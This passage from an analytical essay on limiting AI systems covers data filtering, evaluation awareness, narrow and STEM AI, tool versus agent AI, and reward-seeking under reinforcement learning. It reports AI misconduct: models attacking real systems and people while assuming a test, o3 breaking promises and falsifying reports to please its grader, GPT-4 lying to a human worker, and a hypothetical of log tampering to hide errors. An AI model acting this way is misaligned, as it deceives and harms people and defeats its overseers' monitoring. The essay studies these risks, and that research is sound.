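A model might also piece together what the filter removed. In the main example from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further training using only distances and directions between familiar cities and five cities with made-up names, such as "City 50337". The familiar cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, and no single example revealed which city it was. After about 5,000 examples for each renamed city, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France and what people eat there. It did so without writing out any reasoning, so a person reading its output would not have seen the inference. In another task, models trained on the results of individual coin flips could report that a coin was biased.

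This ability was unreliable. The models never learned some of the mathematical functions in a third task, and smaller models had more trouble with complicated patterns. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both models, and both are very weak by current standards.

The task in the Paris example is easier than reconstructing a missing science, because GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to connect that information with a new name. A model trained without virology would have no comparable information to draw on, and its remaining training text might contain too few clues to reconstruct the subject.

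Self-knowledge looks much more like the Paris case. A model that still has a basic idea of what AI systems are, and then completes thousands of graded tasks, only has to infer that the description applies to itself. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites an experiment in which models could describe behavior they had learned in training. If models can learn this much about themselves from training, removing articles about AI will not keep them ignorant for long.

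### Facts that arrive during use

People can also give the model the knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and filtered models answered them well when each came with a summary of a paper containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection overall than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied documents. The danger is smaller when the document is easy to find, because the person could have read it without any AI, and greater when the model can explain or combine documents that the person would not understand.

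This limit applies to nearly every useful agent. A model's training data ends months before anyone uses the model, so an agent has to look up today's prices, the customer's last email and the current state of the code. If it can search the web, it can also read about AI safety tests. A company could filter the search results too, but a programmer's assistant that cannot open technical websites would be much less useful.

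Some of what an agent must know about its surroundings is very close to situational awareness. An agent with false information about where it is can do serious damage while following its instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured and the connection was real.

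Ignorance was only part of the problem in a similar case. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

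A model that had never read about simulated tests might be slower to assume that its victims were imaginary, which could make it safer. But the second finding suggests that correct beliefs alone would not have stopped the attacks.

### What current models know about being tested

The leading models know a lot about their situation. Cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models. If a model can recognize when it is being tested, monitoring may not make up for the weaker tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening.

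A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would, so Anthropic tried to measure whether the suspicion affects what the model does. Investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during behavioral audits, and a judge model scored each transcript. The scores indicated that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and that this had affected a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, these figures do not measure how much the behavior changed or whether it became better or worse.

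Companies filter training data mostly for reasons other than removing dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual material and unnecessary personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much dangerous knowledge current models lack.

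### Which jobs need the missing knowledge

Removing detailed knowledge of biological threats sacrifices the least useful work, because few people need it for their jobs and the experiments found little effect on other subjects. But it makes the model much less useful to those who do need it, such as vaccine researchers and epidemic planners. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a model that can look up the missing material in a restricted database. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to approved users. Their results indicate that a developer could add the missing subject back without training a second model from scratch.

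Removing medical knowledge hardly affected the model's knowledge of physics, but no hospital would want to use the resulting model. However precise the filter, removing a subject that many people use at work will sacrifice about as much value as that work provides.

Removing a model's knowledge of AI lowers its benchmark scores only slightly, but none of the seven benchmarks measured its ability to do AI research. Machine learning engineers would lose a great deal, and so would anyone hoping to automate safety research, which is the job Karnofsky had in mind for limited systems. A developer could first train a model without this knowledge, test it while it is less able to recognize the tests, and then teach it the field under close supervision. The developer would then have to check that the model's behavior had not changed, since the earlier tests were done before it learned the field.

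Even a model that does safety research could do without some details, such as the exact questions in the next evaluation or the warning signs that a monitor looks for. Leaving these out of its training data would barely reduce its usefulness, because hardly any other work depends on them.

Withholding facts about an agent's immediate surroundings limits the work it can do more than withholding other facts does. An agent that pays a company's bills has to know whether it is using the real bank account or a practice copy, and if the company tells it the truth, it also learns when it is not in a test. The company can still withhold which payments its auditors will check, as it would from a human bookkeeper.

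## Systems confined to one domain or to a formal world

Developers can train a system on a single subject instead of removing subjects from a general model's training data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, learned from protein sequences and known structures. That data doesn't describe companies or computers, so AlphaFold has no way to learn that it has developers who might switch it off.

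A narrow system can still act. A self-driving car makes decisions that could kill someone, but it cannot write a persuasive email or break into a server. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that operating autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills, so relying on many narrow tools might reduce the risk of losing control of AI. They also suggest that narrow systems may be easier to understand and verify.

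### STEM AI

A system could also know a great deal of science but very little about people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls this STEM AI. Developers would train it only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal activity to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. To deceive people, a system has to predict what they will notice and believe, and one that had learned almost nothing about them would be bad at this.

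Hubinger judges proposals by four criteria. A proposal has *outer alignment* if a system that perfectly pursued its training objective would be safe, and *inner alignment* if the trained system pursues that objective. The other two criteria, *training competitiveness* and *performance competitiveness*, measure the safety tax in building the system and in using it.

STEM AI is weak on outer alignment, because a system whose only goal was to solve equations could still solve more of them by taking over more computers. The hope is that it never learns that those computers exist. Even then, someone might ask it to design a better problem-solving program, and that program might not have the same limits.

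How much the system learns about people depends on the scientific field. A library of formal proofs contains almost nothing about people, but medicine is largely about them, and ordinary research papers mention authors, funders and laboratories. The restriction is therefore easiest to apply in pure mathematics and hardest in some of the fields where the work would be most valuable.

A STEM AI could prove theorems, lay out a circuit or look for a catalyst for a given reaction, but it could not interview customers or write a grant application. If a company wanted its batteries to charge faster, someone would have to turn that goal into a precise chemistry problem and then work out whether the answer was practical to manufacture. A STEM AI could help with the mathematical side of safety research, such as the bounds LawZero is trying to prove, but not with studying how chatbots manipulate their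 users.

### Drexler's services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thought that bounded systems could eventually do nearly all useful work. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service does a particular task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources, then delivers the result and stops. Developing new services is also a service, so the collection could keep expanding to new tasks without any single system that does everything or has goals beyond its current job.

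Drexler used this idea to answer the claim that rapid self-improvement requires an agent. AI research consists of tasks such as proposing a network design, writing the code, running tests and comparing the results. Different systems can do these tasks, and people can decide which results to use. Progress could then speed up without any system rewriting itself. Drexler argued that people could get most of the benefits of a general agent without building one, not that such an agent was impossible.

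The difficulty is coordinating the services. To run a company, someone has to decide which services to use and in what order, and what to do when two give conflicting results. A person can do this, but only at human speed. A program that did it well would need a broad understanding of the business, and would look a lot like the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

Another common reply is that general systems may be cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model costs $1 billion to train and is useful for 1,000 kinds of work, while a specialist for each kind costs $20 million. Training all the specialists would cost $20 billion. But a specialist can be much smaller and cheaper to run. If it saves 1.8 cents per answer, the savings cover its training cost after about 1.1 billion answers. It would then make sense to use specialists for a few very common tasks and the general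 model for everything else.

So far, the market has mostly favored general models. Michaud and colleagues note that the most competent systems in any domain are now general, and that most specialized models are general models with some further training. Companies sell services that resemble Drexler's, such as coding assistants and customer service chatbots, but the same general model can run both, so their limits can be removed as easily as any other restriction in a scaffold.

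### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

General models may do well for reasons besides cost. Michaud and colleagues tested whether a network can learn a difficult skill at all if it is trained only on data for that skill.

The task uses strings of 64 ones and zeros. Each of the four simple skills requires the network to find the *parity* of four particular positions in the string, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. If the four positions contain 1, 0, 1 and 1, the parity is odd because there are three ones. The composite skill is to find the parity of all sixteen positions together. Extra digits at the start of the string indicate which skill to use, but the network has to learn which positions matter.

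When the training data contained both the simple skills and the composite one, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite skill within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite skill, none of the 40 learned it within the same limit, even though they had much more practice at it than the networks trained on the mixed data, where it made up only a fifth of the examples.

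Parity is hard to learn because there is no partial credit. Changing any one of the sixteen digits reverses the answer, so a network that has found fifteen of the right positions still does no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has already learned the simple skills can take a shortcut:

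parity of 16 digits = parity of the four smaller parities

A network with two hidden layers can compute the four smaller parities in its first layer and combine them in its second. Consistent with this explanation, networks with two hidden layers learned much faster than networks with one. But 19 of the networks with one hidden layer also learned the composite skill from mixed data, so broad training must also help in some other way.

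Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and do not know whether real tasks have such strong effects. Driving is a counterexample, since a self-driving car does not need to learn from a huge collection of text. The result is more worrying for work such as law, where understanding a contract requires knowledge of ordinary language, business and what people usually intend. If a developer left all of that out of training to make the system safer, the system might never learn the law properly.

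### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

A developer could instead train a general model and then keep only the part that does one job. *Pruning* does this by removing pieces of the network and retraining what is left. *Distillation* does it by training a small new network to imitate a large one.

Skills in the parity networks usually shared neurons, which made it harder to prune one and keep another. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate composite skills and tried to remove one by deleting the neurons that mattered least to the other. A little retraining often partly restored the unwanted skill, although this varied a lot between networks.

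They got a better result by first training the network on the wanted skill with a penalty for using many neurons. The network then minimized

loss + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

where each group *g* contains the weights θᵢ connected to one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the square root, the penalty keeps pushing on a neuron's weights even when they are already small, so neurons that contribute little end up at zero. In the network they examined, this removed the unwanted skill so thoroughly that they could not restore it at any level of pruning.

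For a more realistic test, the researchers made small models that predict Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model, and retrained it on Python, then compared it with small networks trained from scratch and others distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B, meaning trained to imitate it. For a given size, the pruned models needed much less data to reach the same accuracy. Pruning also beat distillation at recognizing handwritten even digits. Both comparisons assume that the general model already exists, and the language model results are tentative because the researchers did not fully tune every method.

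With enough retraining, removing random parts of Llama worked as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. This suggests Llama has no separate set of "Python neurons" to keep. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so the experiment shows how to make a smaller specialist model but not whether that model has lost other knowledge or abilities. It might still contain dangerous knowledge or a bad goal from its general training. Somebody also still has to build the general model, which they could sell or misuse, or which could be stolen.

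Whether strong specialists are possible may depend on what makes general models intelligent, a question Michaud and colleagues leave open. If general models contain a large collection of separate skills, a developer should in principle be able to copy the useful ones into a smaller network. If they rely on one general method of reasoning, a specialist might need nearly all of that method to reason equally well.

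### Specialists and general models in real fields

In a 2025 comparison, Foundation-Sec-8B, a cybersecurity model from Cisco, matched a general Llama model almost nine times its size on some security tests. This specialization saves a lot of computing power for a company that wants to run the model on its own computers. But Cisco made the model by further training a smaller general Llama model on security texts, so its knowledge is not limited to security.

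DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In its developers' tests, it proved six of 15 problems from recent editions of AIME, an American contest for school students. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model, answered eight of them correctly when its most common answer over several attempts was counted. Writing a full formal proof is harder than giving a correct number, so DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was not necessarily worse at mathematics. It also began as a version of DeepSeek-V3. Both models are now well out of date, as AI has since proved far harder theorems.

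Both specialists began with broad training on human writing, so neither has the safety benefits of AlphaFold or STEM AI. Systems without that training do best where the input is not language and there is plenty of data with clear right answers, as with protein structures. A drug company can also have a general agent use AlphaFold as a tool, which provides AlphaFold's accuracy but brings back the risks of a general agent.

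### Varied training and reward-seeking

Another argument for narrow systems concerns the goals they learn. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes particular traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what would earn a high score and does that.

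Suppose developers can give a model 10,000 practice attempts. If they spread these over 10 tasks, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each and can learn the best way to do it. If they spread them over 1,000 tasks, it gets only 10 attempts at each. It may not master many of the tasks, but it has 10,000 chances to learn to guess what a grader will reward.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a toy model, gives a more detailed account. The basic idea resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

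d*p*/d*t* = α *p*(1 − *p*)(*s*_R − *s*_L)

Here *p* is the share of attempts in which the model thinks about reward, *s*_R is its average score when it does, *s*_L is its average score when it relies on task-specific skills, and α sets the speed of learning. Reward-seeking spreads as long as *s*_R exceeds *s*_L. If *p* starts at 1%, though, the task-specific skills get 99% of the practice, so *s*_L may overtake *s*_R before reward-seeking becomes common. Adding environments makes this less likely if reward-seeking carries over between environments at least as well as the task-specific skills do. In the toy model, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at first.

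The essay acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help the model when it does think about reward. A commenter also noted that arithmetic carries over between tasks without being reward-seeking. Varied training should favor any widely useful skill, including careful reading and checking one's own work. Such skills help make general models so useful, and a developer who narrows the training to avoid reward-seeking may lose them too.

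Experiments on reward-seeking have given mixed results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of one model the preferences of its grader and of someone else, such as its users. The versions with more reinforcement learning followed the grader's preferences more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried this on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared different amounts of training, so they do not directly test whether variety affects reward-seeking.

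Narrow training also does not prevent reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. His example of reward hacking is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles to collect points, although the program controlling it had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model might behave better in training, for example by refusing to cheat on a coding test because it expects to be caught. That is more dangerous in the long run because the model might cheat once it believes that nobody is checking, while a narrow system's cheating is usually easier to see.

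### Whether narrow systems can cause large harm

Limiting a model to one domain offers little protection if the domain itself is dangerous. Limiting it to virology might even make the potential harm worse, although limiting it to poetry prevents such harm. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control depends on general AI, but argues that an expert could use a narrow biology model to develop a new weapon. Narrow systems could also carry out large cyberattacks.

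Christiano and another researcher, Richard Ngo, disagreed about a slower kind of disaster that Christiano had described. In it, automated reasoning becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, until human intentions no longer determine where society is heading. For example, police forces might use automated reasoning to hide their failures and suppress complaints, creating a false sense of security.

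Ngo took this as a warning about narrow systems and doubted that they could hide police failures for years. A system would have to predict how journalists, researchers and politicians would respond and plan around all of them, which requires general reasoning. Training a narrow system to do this would also be hard, since finding out whether a scheme had worked might take months. Ngo expected narrow AI to give people more control over the future, through better search, translation and scientific tools. He also thought that large companies had enough spare money to avoid catastrophic shortcuts, and that governments would punish those that took them.

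He did take some narrow dangers seriously, especially manipulation. A system can practice persuasion on huge numbers of people and quickly see what works, and what it learns stays useful because human psychology changes little.

Christiano replied that he had in mind systems that understood the world in detail, not narrow systems in particular, and that the trial and error was in how people selected them. He agreed that reasoning that does not steer toward any outcome is not much of a concern. Ngo gave Facebook's news feed as an example of a system that pushes society toward polarization without being an agent. Christiano thought the feed steered the world toward polarization about as much as a toaster steers it toward more toast, because improving the feed would not make it better at causing polarization.

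Christiano and Ngo still disagreed about whether systems trained on short, measurable tasks would stay limited to them. Christiano thought a model trained to plan 100 days ahead might also be able to plan 10,000 days ahead, for example by first gathering money and influence that would be useful for almost any goal. Ngo thought a model able to reason that far ahead could probably also understand goals that are hard to measure, just as people can follow vague instructions in a new job. Christiano thought this was possible but saw no reason to count on it.

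In a separate discussion, Christiano described how even a system for writing code could acquire long-term goals. Suppose developers reward it for how well its code seems to perform in the first hour, and it learns to hide errors by tampering with the logs. Weeks later, the developers discover this and train it not to. It might learn to stop tampering, or to tamper only in ways that nobody will ever discover, which requires planning much further ahead. A critic replied that companies would take such tampering seriously because, like a dishonest employee, it would hurt their business. Christiano thought that many would choose the quick fix anyway if a proper solution was difficult and their competitors were not waiting. He still thought that deliberately sticking to systems with narrow, short-term goals could delay when these problems become fatal, though not indefinitely.

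## Why systems that act tend to overtake systems that answer

Limited systems delay the risks of agents only while people keep choosing them, and Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect people to stop. Agents are more useful, because no person has to carry out each step. They also become better at thinking, because they choose which data to gather, which computations to run and which experiments to try. The argument assumes only that customers prefer results to advice, whereas Armstrong's requires a tool to recommend building an agent. Most of Branwen's examples date from before 2020, so newer systems are a fair test of both claims.

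### The person as the slowest step

A driver who opens Google Maps wants to be at the destination, and the directions are only a means to that. Branwen argues that most work is like this, and that the person who turns advice into results becomes the bottleneck as AI improves. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and an AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

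1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Branwen gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. Making the program ten times faster makes trading only 1.8 times faster, and no improvement to the program alone can make trading more than twice as fast. Removing the overseer after the tenfold speedup would make trading another 11 times faster. A firm might therefore replace the person with an AI that is worse in most other respects.

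The person can also become the weakest part of the team. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

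Chess suits automation unusually well because every game has a clear result and the program has all the relevant information. But a manager reviewing a contract may know that the client is about to go bankrupt, when the AI had no way to find out. Branwen accepts that unusual situations, regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

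The industry has moved the way he predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites a January 2025 post in which OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman expected agents to "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft and Google promoted agents at their 2025 conferences. These announcements show where companies expected demand, but they don't measure how much the agents were worth to customers.

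### Choosing what to find out

Branwen's shortest argument for the second claim is that an agent can do everything a tool can, since it can always choose to only answer. The best agent should then be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to benefit from its experiments. Even then, the argument shows only that agents can match tools. How much better they do depends on how much there is to gain from choosing actions.

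An AI that chooses its own tests can sometimes learn from far fewer of them. Suppose a metal part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an AI has to find that temperature to within about one degree. It needs roughly 1,000 tests if the temperatures are random, but only about ten if it chooses them, because it can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range each time. The number of random tests grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error as a share of the range, while the number of chosen tests grows only with log(1/ε).

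For some skills, passively collected data may contain almost nothing useful. A record of random robot arm movements would probably include no successful grips, whereas a robot that can practice will repeat its best attempt and improve on it. Records of experts' work have gaps too, because experts avoid the worst mistakes. A tool that learns only from these records may not recognize those mistakes. Branwen concludes that such a tool could be dangerous outside routine use, even though it isn't an agent.

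However, he uses "action" very broadly. His examples include attention, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input, and choosing how much a network changes at each step of training. An ordinary question-answering system can do both without affecting anything outside the computer. A tool can also propose experiments for people to carry out, as Karnofsky and Bengio suggest. In the temperature example it would still need only ten tests, so the restriction would add ten rounds of waiting. The tool falls much further behind when learning takes millions of attempts, as it did for AlphaGo. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself.

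Reasoning models support Branwen's view that choosing computations makes a system better at thinking. Reinforcement learning teaches these models to work through a problem at length before answering, which Branwen would count as a kind of action. But a reasoning model that only displays its answer is still a tool. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that when OpenAI's o3 received abstract puzzles as text, more reasoning helped it more than access to the programming language Python did. When the puzzles came as images, more reasoning alone made little difference, but Python helped substantially, probably because it let o3 use image-processing software.

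Branwen also admits that training systems to make such choices is harder and can take far more computing power. He calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

### The same model with and without tools

The clearest comparison is in geochemistry, where *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about the chemistry of water and minerals. Each model answered directly, answered after writing out its reasoning, and answered after running PHREEQC, a standard simulation program.

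| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first | With the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 38.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5% | 40.5% | 23.5% |

Always choosing the most common correct letter would score 31.5%, so most models' scores without the simulator show little knowledge. Sonnet wrote 140 times as much text when it reasoned first, but its score rose only six points. Using the simulator roughly doubled the best models' scores. The test favors models that use the simulator, though, because Zhang and colleagues took every correct answer from its output.

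Each of the five models that improved with the simulator also got between 10 and 32 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. Gemini did worse overall because it often used up its 24 permitted steps looking through the results and never gave an answer. When the program returned the results directly instead of an outline, Gemini's score rose to 47.0%.

Tools help less when the hard part is interpreting evidence. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, asked models 1,116 questions about laboratory results such as spectra and microscope images. All eleven models they tested with tools did better, but the best score rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%, and the largest gain was from 36.6% to 45.5%. The researchers attributed 708 corrections and 250 new errors to the tools. Nearly half of the corrections came from looking up facts, while the most common cause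 of new errors was failing to combine the tool's output properly with the original evidence. Some of the difference in scores may also come from differences in how the models received the questions.

*Sci-MMR* (2026) found a similar balance in another test of scientific reasoning, where using tools corrected 260 wrong answers but made 175 right answers wrong, raising the score by 4.5 percentage points. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could also search the web and run code.

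Tools matter more when a task calls for exact work on a file or image. In *DecoyCount* (2026), running code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's counting accuracy by 12.6 or 15.6 points, depending on the prompt, on the 301 questions where the model used code to compute an answer. The gain was much larger on 100 practical tasks involving PDF documents. thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% of them by default, 72.7% with Anthropic's scaffold and 87.6% with Python tools.

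Almost none of these gains required a model to change anything outside the computer. The models read web pages, did calculations and ran simulations in isolated workspaces, although even a search query sends some text to the outside world. A company could allow all of that and keep most of the improvement these tests measured, while still requiring approval for emails, payments and changes to live systems. The results are evidence against limiting AI to answering questions, but much weaker evidence against limiting which actions it may take by itself.

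### The loop that turns answers into actions

The geochemistry test had the same models answer directly and then work through a scaffold that let them write, read and list files and run the simulator. The scaffold carried out each step the model specified and returned the result, until the model gave a final answer or reached the step limit. If a person had carried out those steps instead, the system would have been a tool, so a developer may be able to turn a tool into an agent without training the model further.

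Zhang and colleagues credit two 2023 projects, ReAct and Toolformer, with helping to make tool use a core ability of language models. Other researchers soon connected models to chemistry software and laboratory equipment. Models could also use people as tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and told a human worker that it had a vision impairment.

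Running a model in a loop does not always make it a good agent, as Gemini's result shows. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that had little training in using Python. When researchers gave it Python for a mathematics problem, it took an inefficient route to a wrong answer. Leaving tool use out of training therefore makes a model harder to turn into an agent, but someone with access to the model could add that training later.

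For a model that can already use tools, the loop makes much longer work possible. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, in 30 hours. Suppose that took 20,000 checks, and a person needed 30 seconds to run each one and pass back the result. The person would spend 167 hours doing this, more than five times as long as the whole job took.

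Formal proof is an ideal subject for such an agent because a checker can show immediately and reliably whether a proof is correct. The nonprofit METR (2026), which tests AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. This fits Branwen's argument, since an agent learns much less from trial and error when nobody can tell whether an attempt worked.

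Long tasks also cost more than quick answers. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task on the company's benchmark index, where it ranked first. A customer with a simple question has little reason to pay for that, so answering systems should keep a large share of everyday use even if agents do most of the difficult work.

### Whether long tasks require goals

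In 2023 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI cannot become good at long tasks without also becoming goal-directed. Long tasks in the real world run into surprises, so to finish one, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and return to the same goal. Soares says that a system "wants" an outcome if it keeps bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings. In this sense, a chess program "wants" checkmate because it finds a way to win whatever its opponent plays.

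He adds that an AI's goal may not be the one its developers intended. Evolution favored people who left many descendants, but people came to want good food, company and admiration, and they later invented birth control. A capable AI could similarly end up pursuing something that was only correlated with high scores in training. If its developers then tried to switch it off, they would be another obstacle to that goal.

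Soares calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological, and given his definition it is hard to dispute. But a link that follows largely from a definition is a weak guide to danger. A chess program overcomes obstacles on the board but does nothing to stop someone from unplugging the computer, because the plug is not part of its game. We need separate evidence to tell whether an agent that can repair a company's software would also work around its own shutdown, and whether its target differs from the one people gave it.

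Defenders of agents built from language models reply that a predictor without goals can do the reasoning while the scaffold contains a written goal, as in the agent LawZero plans. A language model does take on preferences when it predicts what a character would say, but these may stay weak if it doesn't play one character for the whole task. This reply addresses the worry about unintended targets fairly well, but not the worry about shutdown, because the whole system would still look for ways around obstacles.

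People who make this reply often accept that developers will turn predictors into agents, and consider this a safer way to build agents. Drexler also accepts that dangerous superintelligent agents might emerge easily, perhaps unavoidably, in a world of AI services. He hopes that people could use strong systems they control to counter them.

### What reinforcement learning did to o3

The reply works only if the predictor remains free of goals, but AI companies train their predictors further. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its users and developers wanted or what its grader, the program that scored it, would reward.

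A model behaves the same way in both cases as long as everyone wants the same thing, so the researchers made them disagree. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure was

gap = share of compact code when the grader prefers it − share when users prefer it

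The gap would be about 0 for a model that ignored both preferences and 100 percentage points for one that always followed the grader. The researchers repeated this with two other choices of coding style, and tested conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership, or an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against all three. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The models' responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

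The researchers then tried the method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, although it could not finish the task without that tool. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Reinforcement learning had therefore made o3's honesty depend much more on what the model expected the grader to reward, rather than simply making it more dishonest. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

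Training on cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained an open OpenAI model in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. The retrained model's average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. None of the cheats the retrained model had learned appeared in the invented documents, which suggests that it had picked up a broader tendency to please graders. The gap for Kimi K2.5, another open model, rose only from 2 to 15 points after the same kind of training.

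These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model a target its developers did not intend, which is part of what Soares predicted. They are weaker evidence about agency on long tasks, because most of the tests were short programming problems. The method also does not show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. The trend comes from a single training run, and vigji did not find it in a similar test on Olmo 3.

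The experiment also didn't compare systems that act with systems that answer, and a model doesn't need tools to try to please its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a user asking a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered "4". Putting a person between such a model and the outside world would limit the harm it could do directly, but the person would still be reading answers written for the grader. To prevent this in training, a developer would have to give up reinforcement learning, as LawZero plans to do, or find a way to use it that doesn't teach the model to please its grader.

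## What human approval costs on real tasks

Keeping a person between a model and the outside world takes up that person's time. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The numbers in the following example are all invented.

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and an AI does its part 20 times as fast. Suppose also that people do 20% of the job if they check each of the AI's proposals and carry it out, but only 2% if they just write the instructions and look over the result.

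| | People do 20% | People do 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People's time | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| AI's time | 80/20 = 4 hours | 98/20 = 4.9 hours |
| Total | 24 hours | 6.9 hours |
| Speed-up | 1/(0.20 + 0.80/20) ≈ 4.2 | 1/(0.02 + 0.98/20) ≈ 14.5 |

Step-by-step approval makes the job take about three and a half times as long, and a faster AI widens the gap. At 100 times human speed, the AI speeds up the job 4.8 times with approval and 34 times without it. These speed-ups can never exceed 5 and 50. For a company with many jobs to do at once, the total time matters less than the staff time, which is 20 hours per job with approval and 2 hours without it. The same staff could therefore handle ten times as many jobs without step-by-step approval.

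### When approval pays for itself

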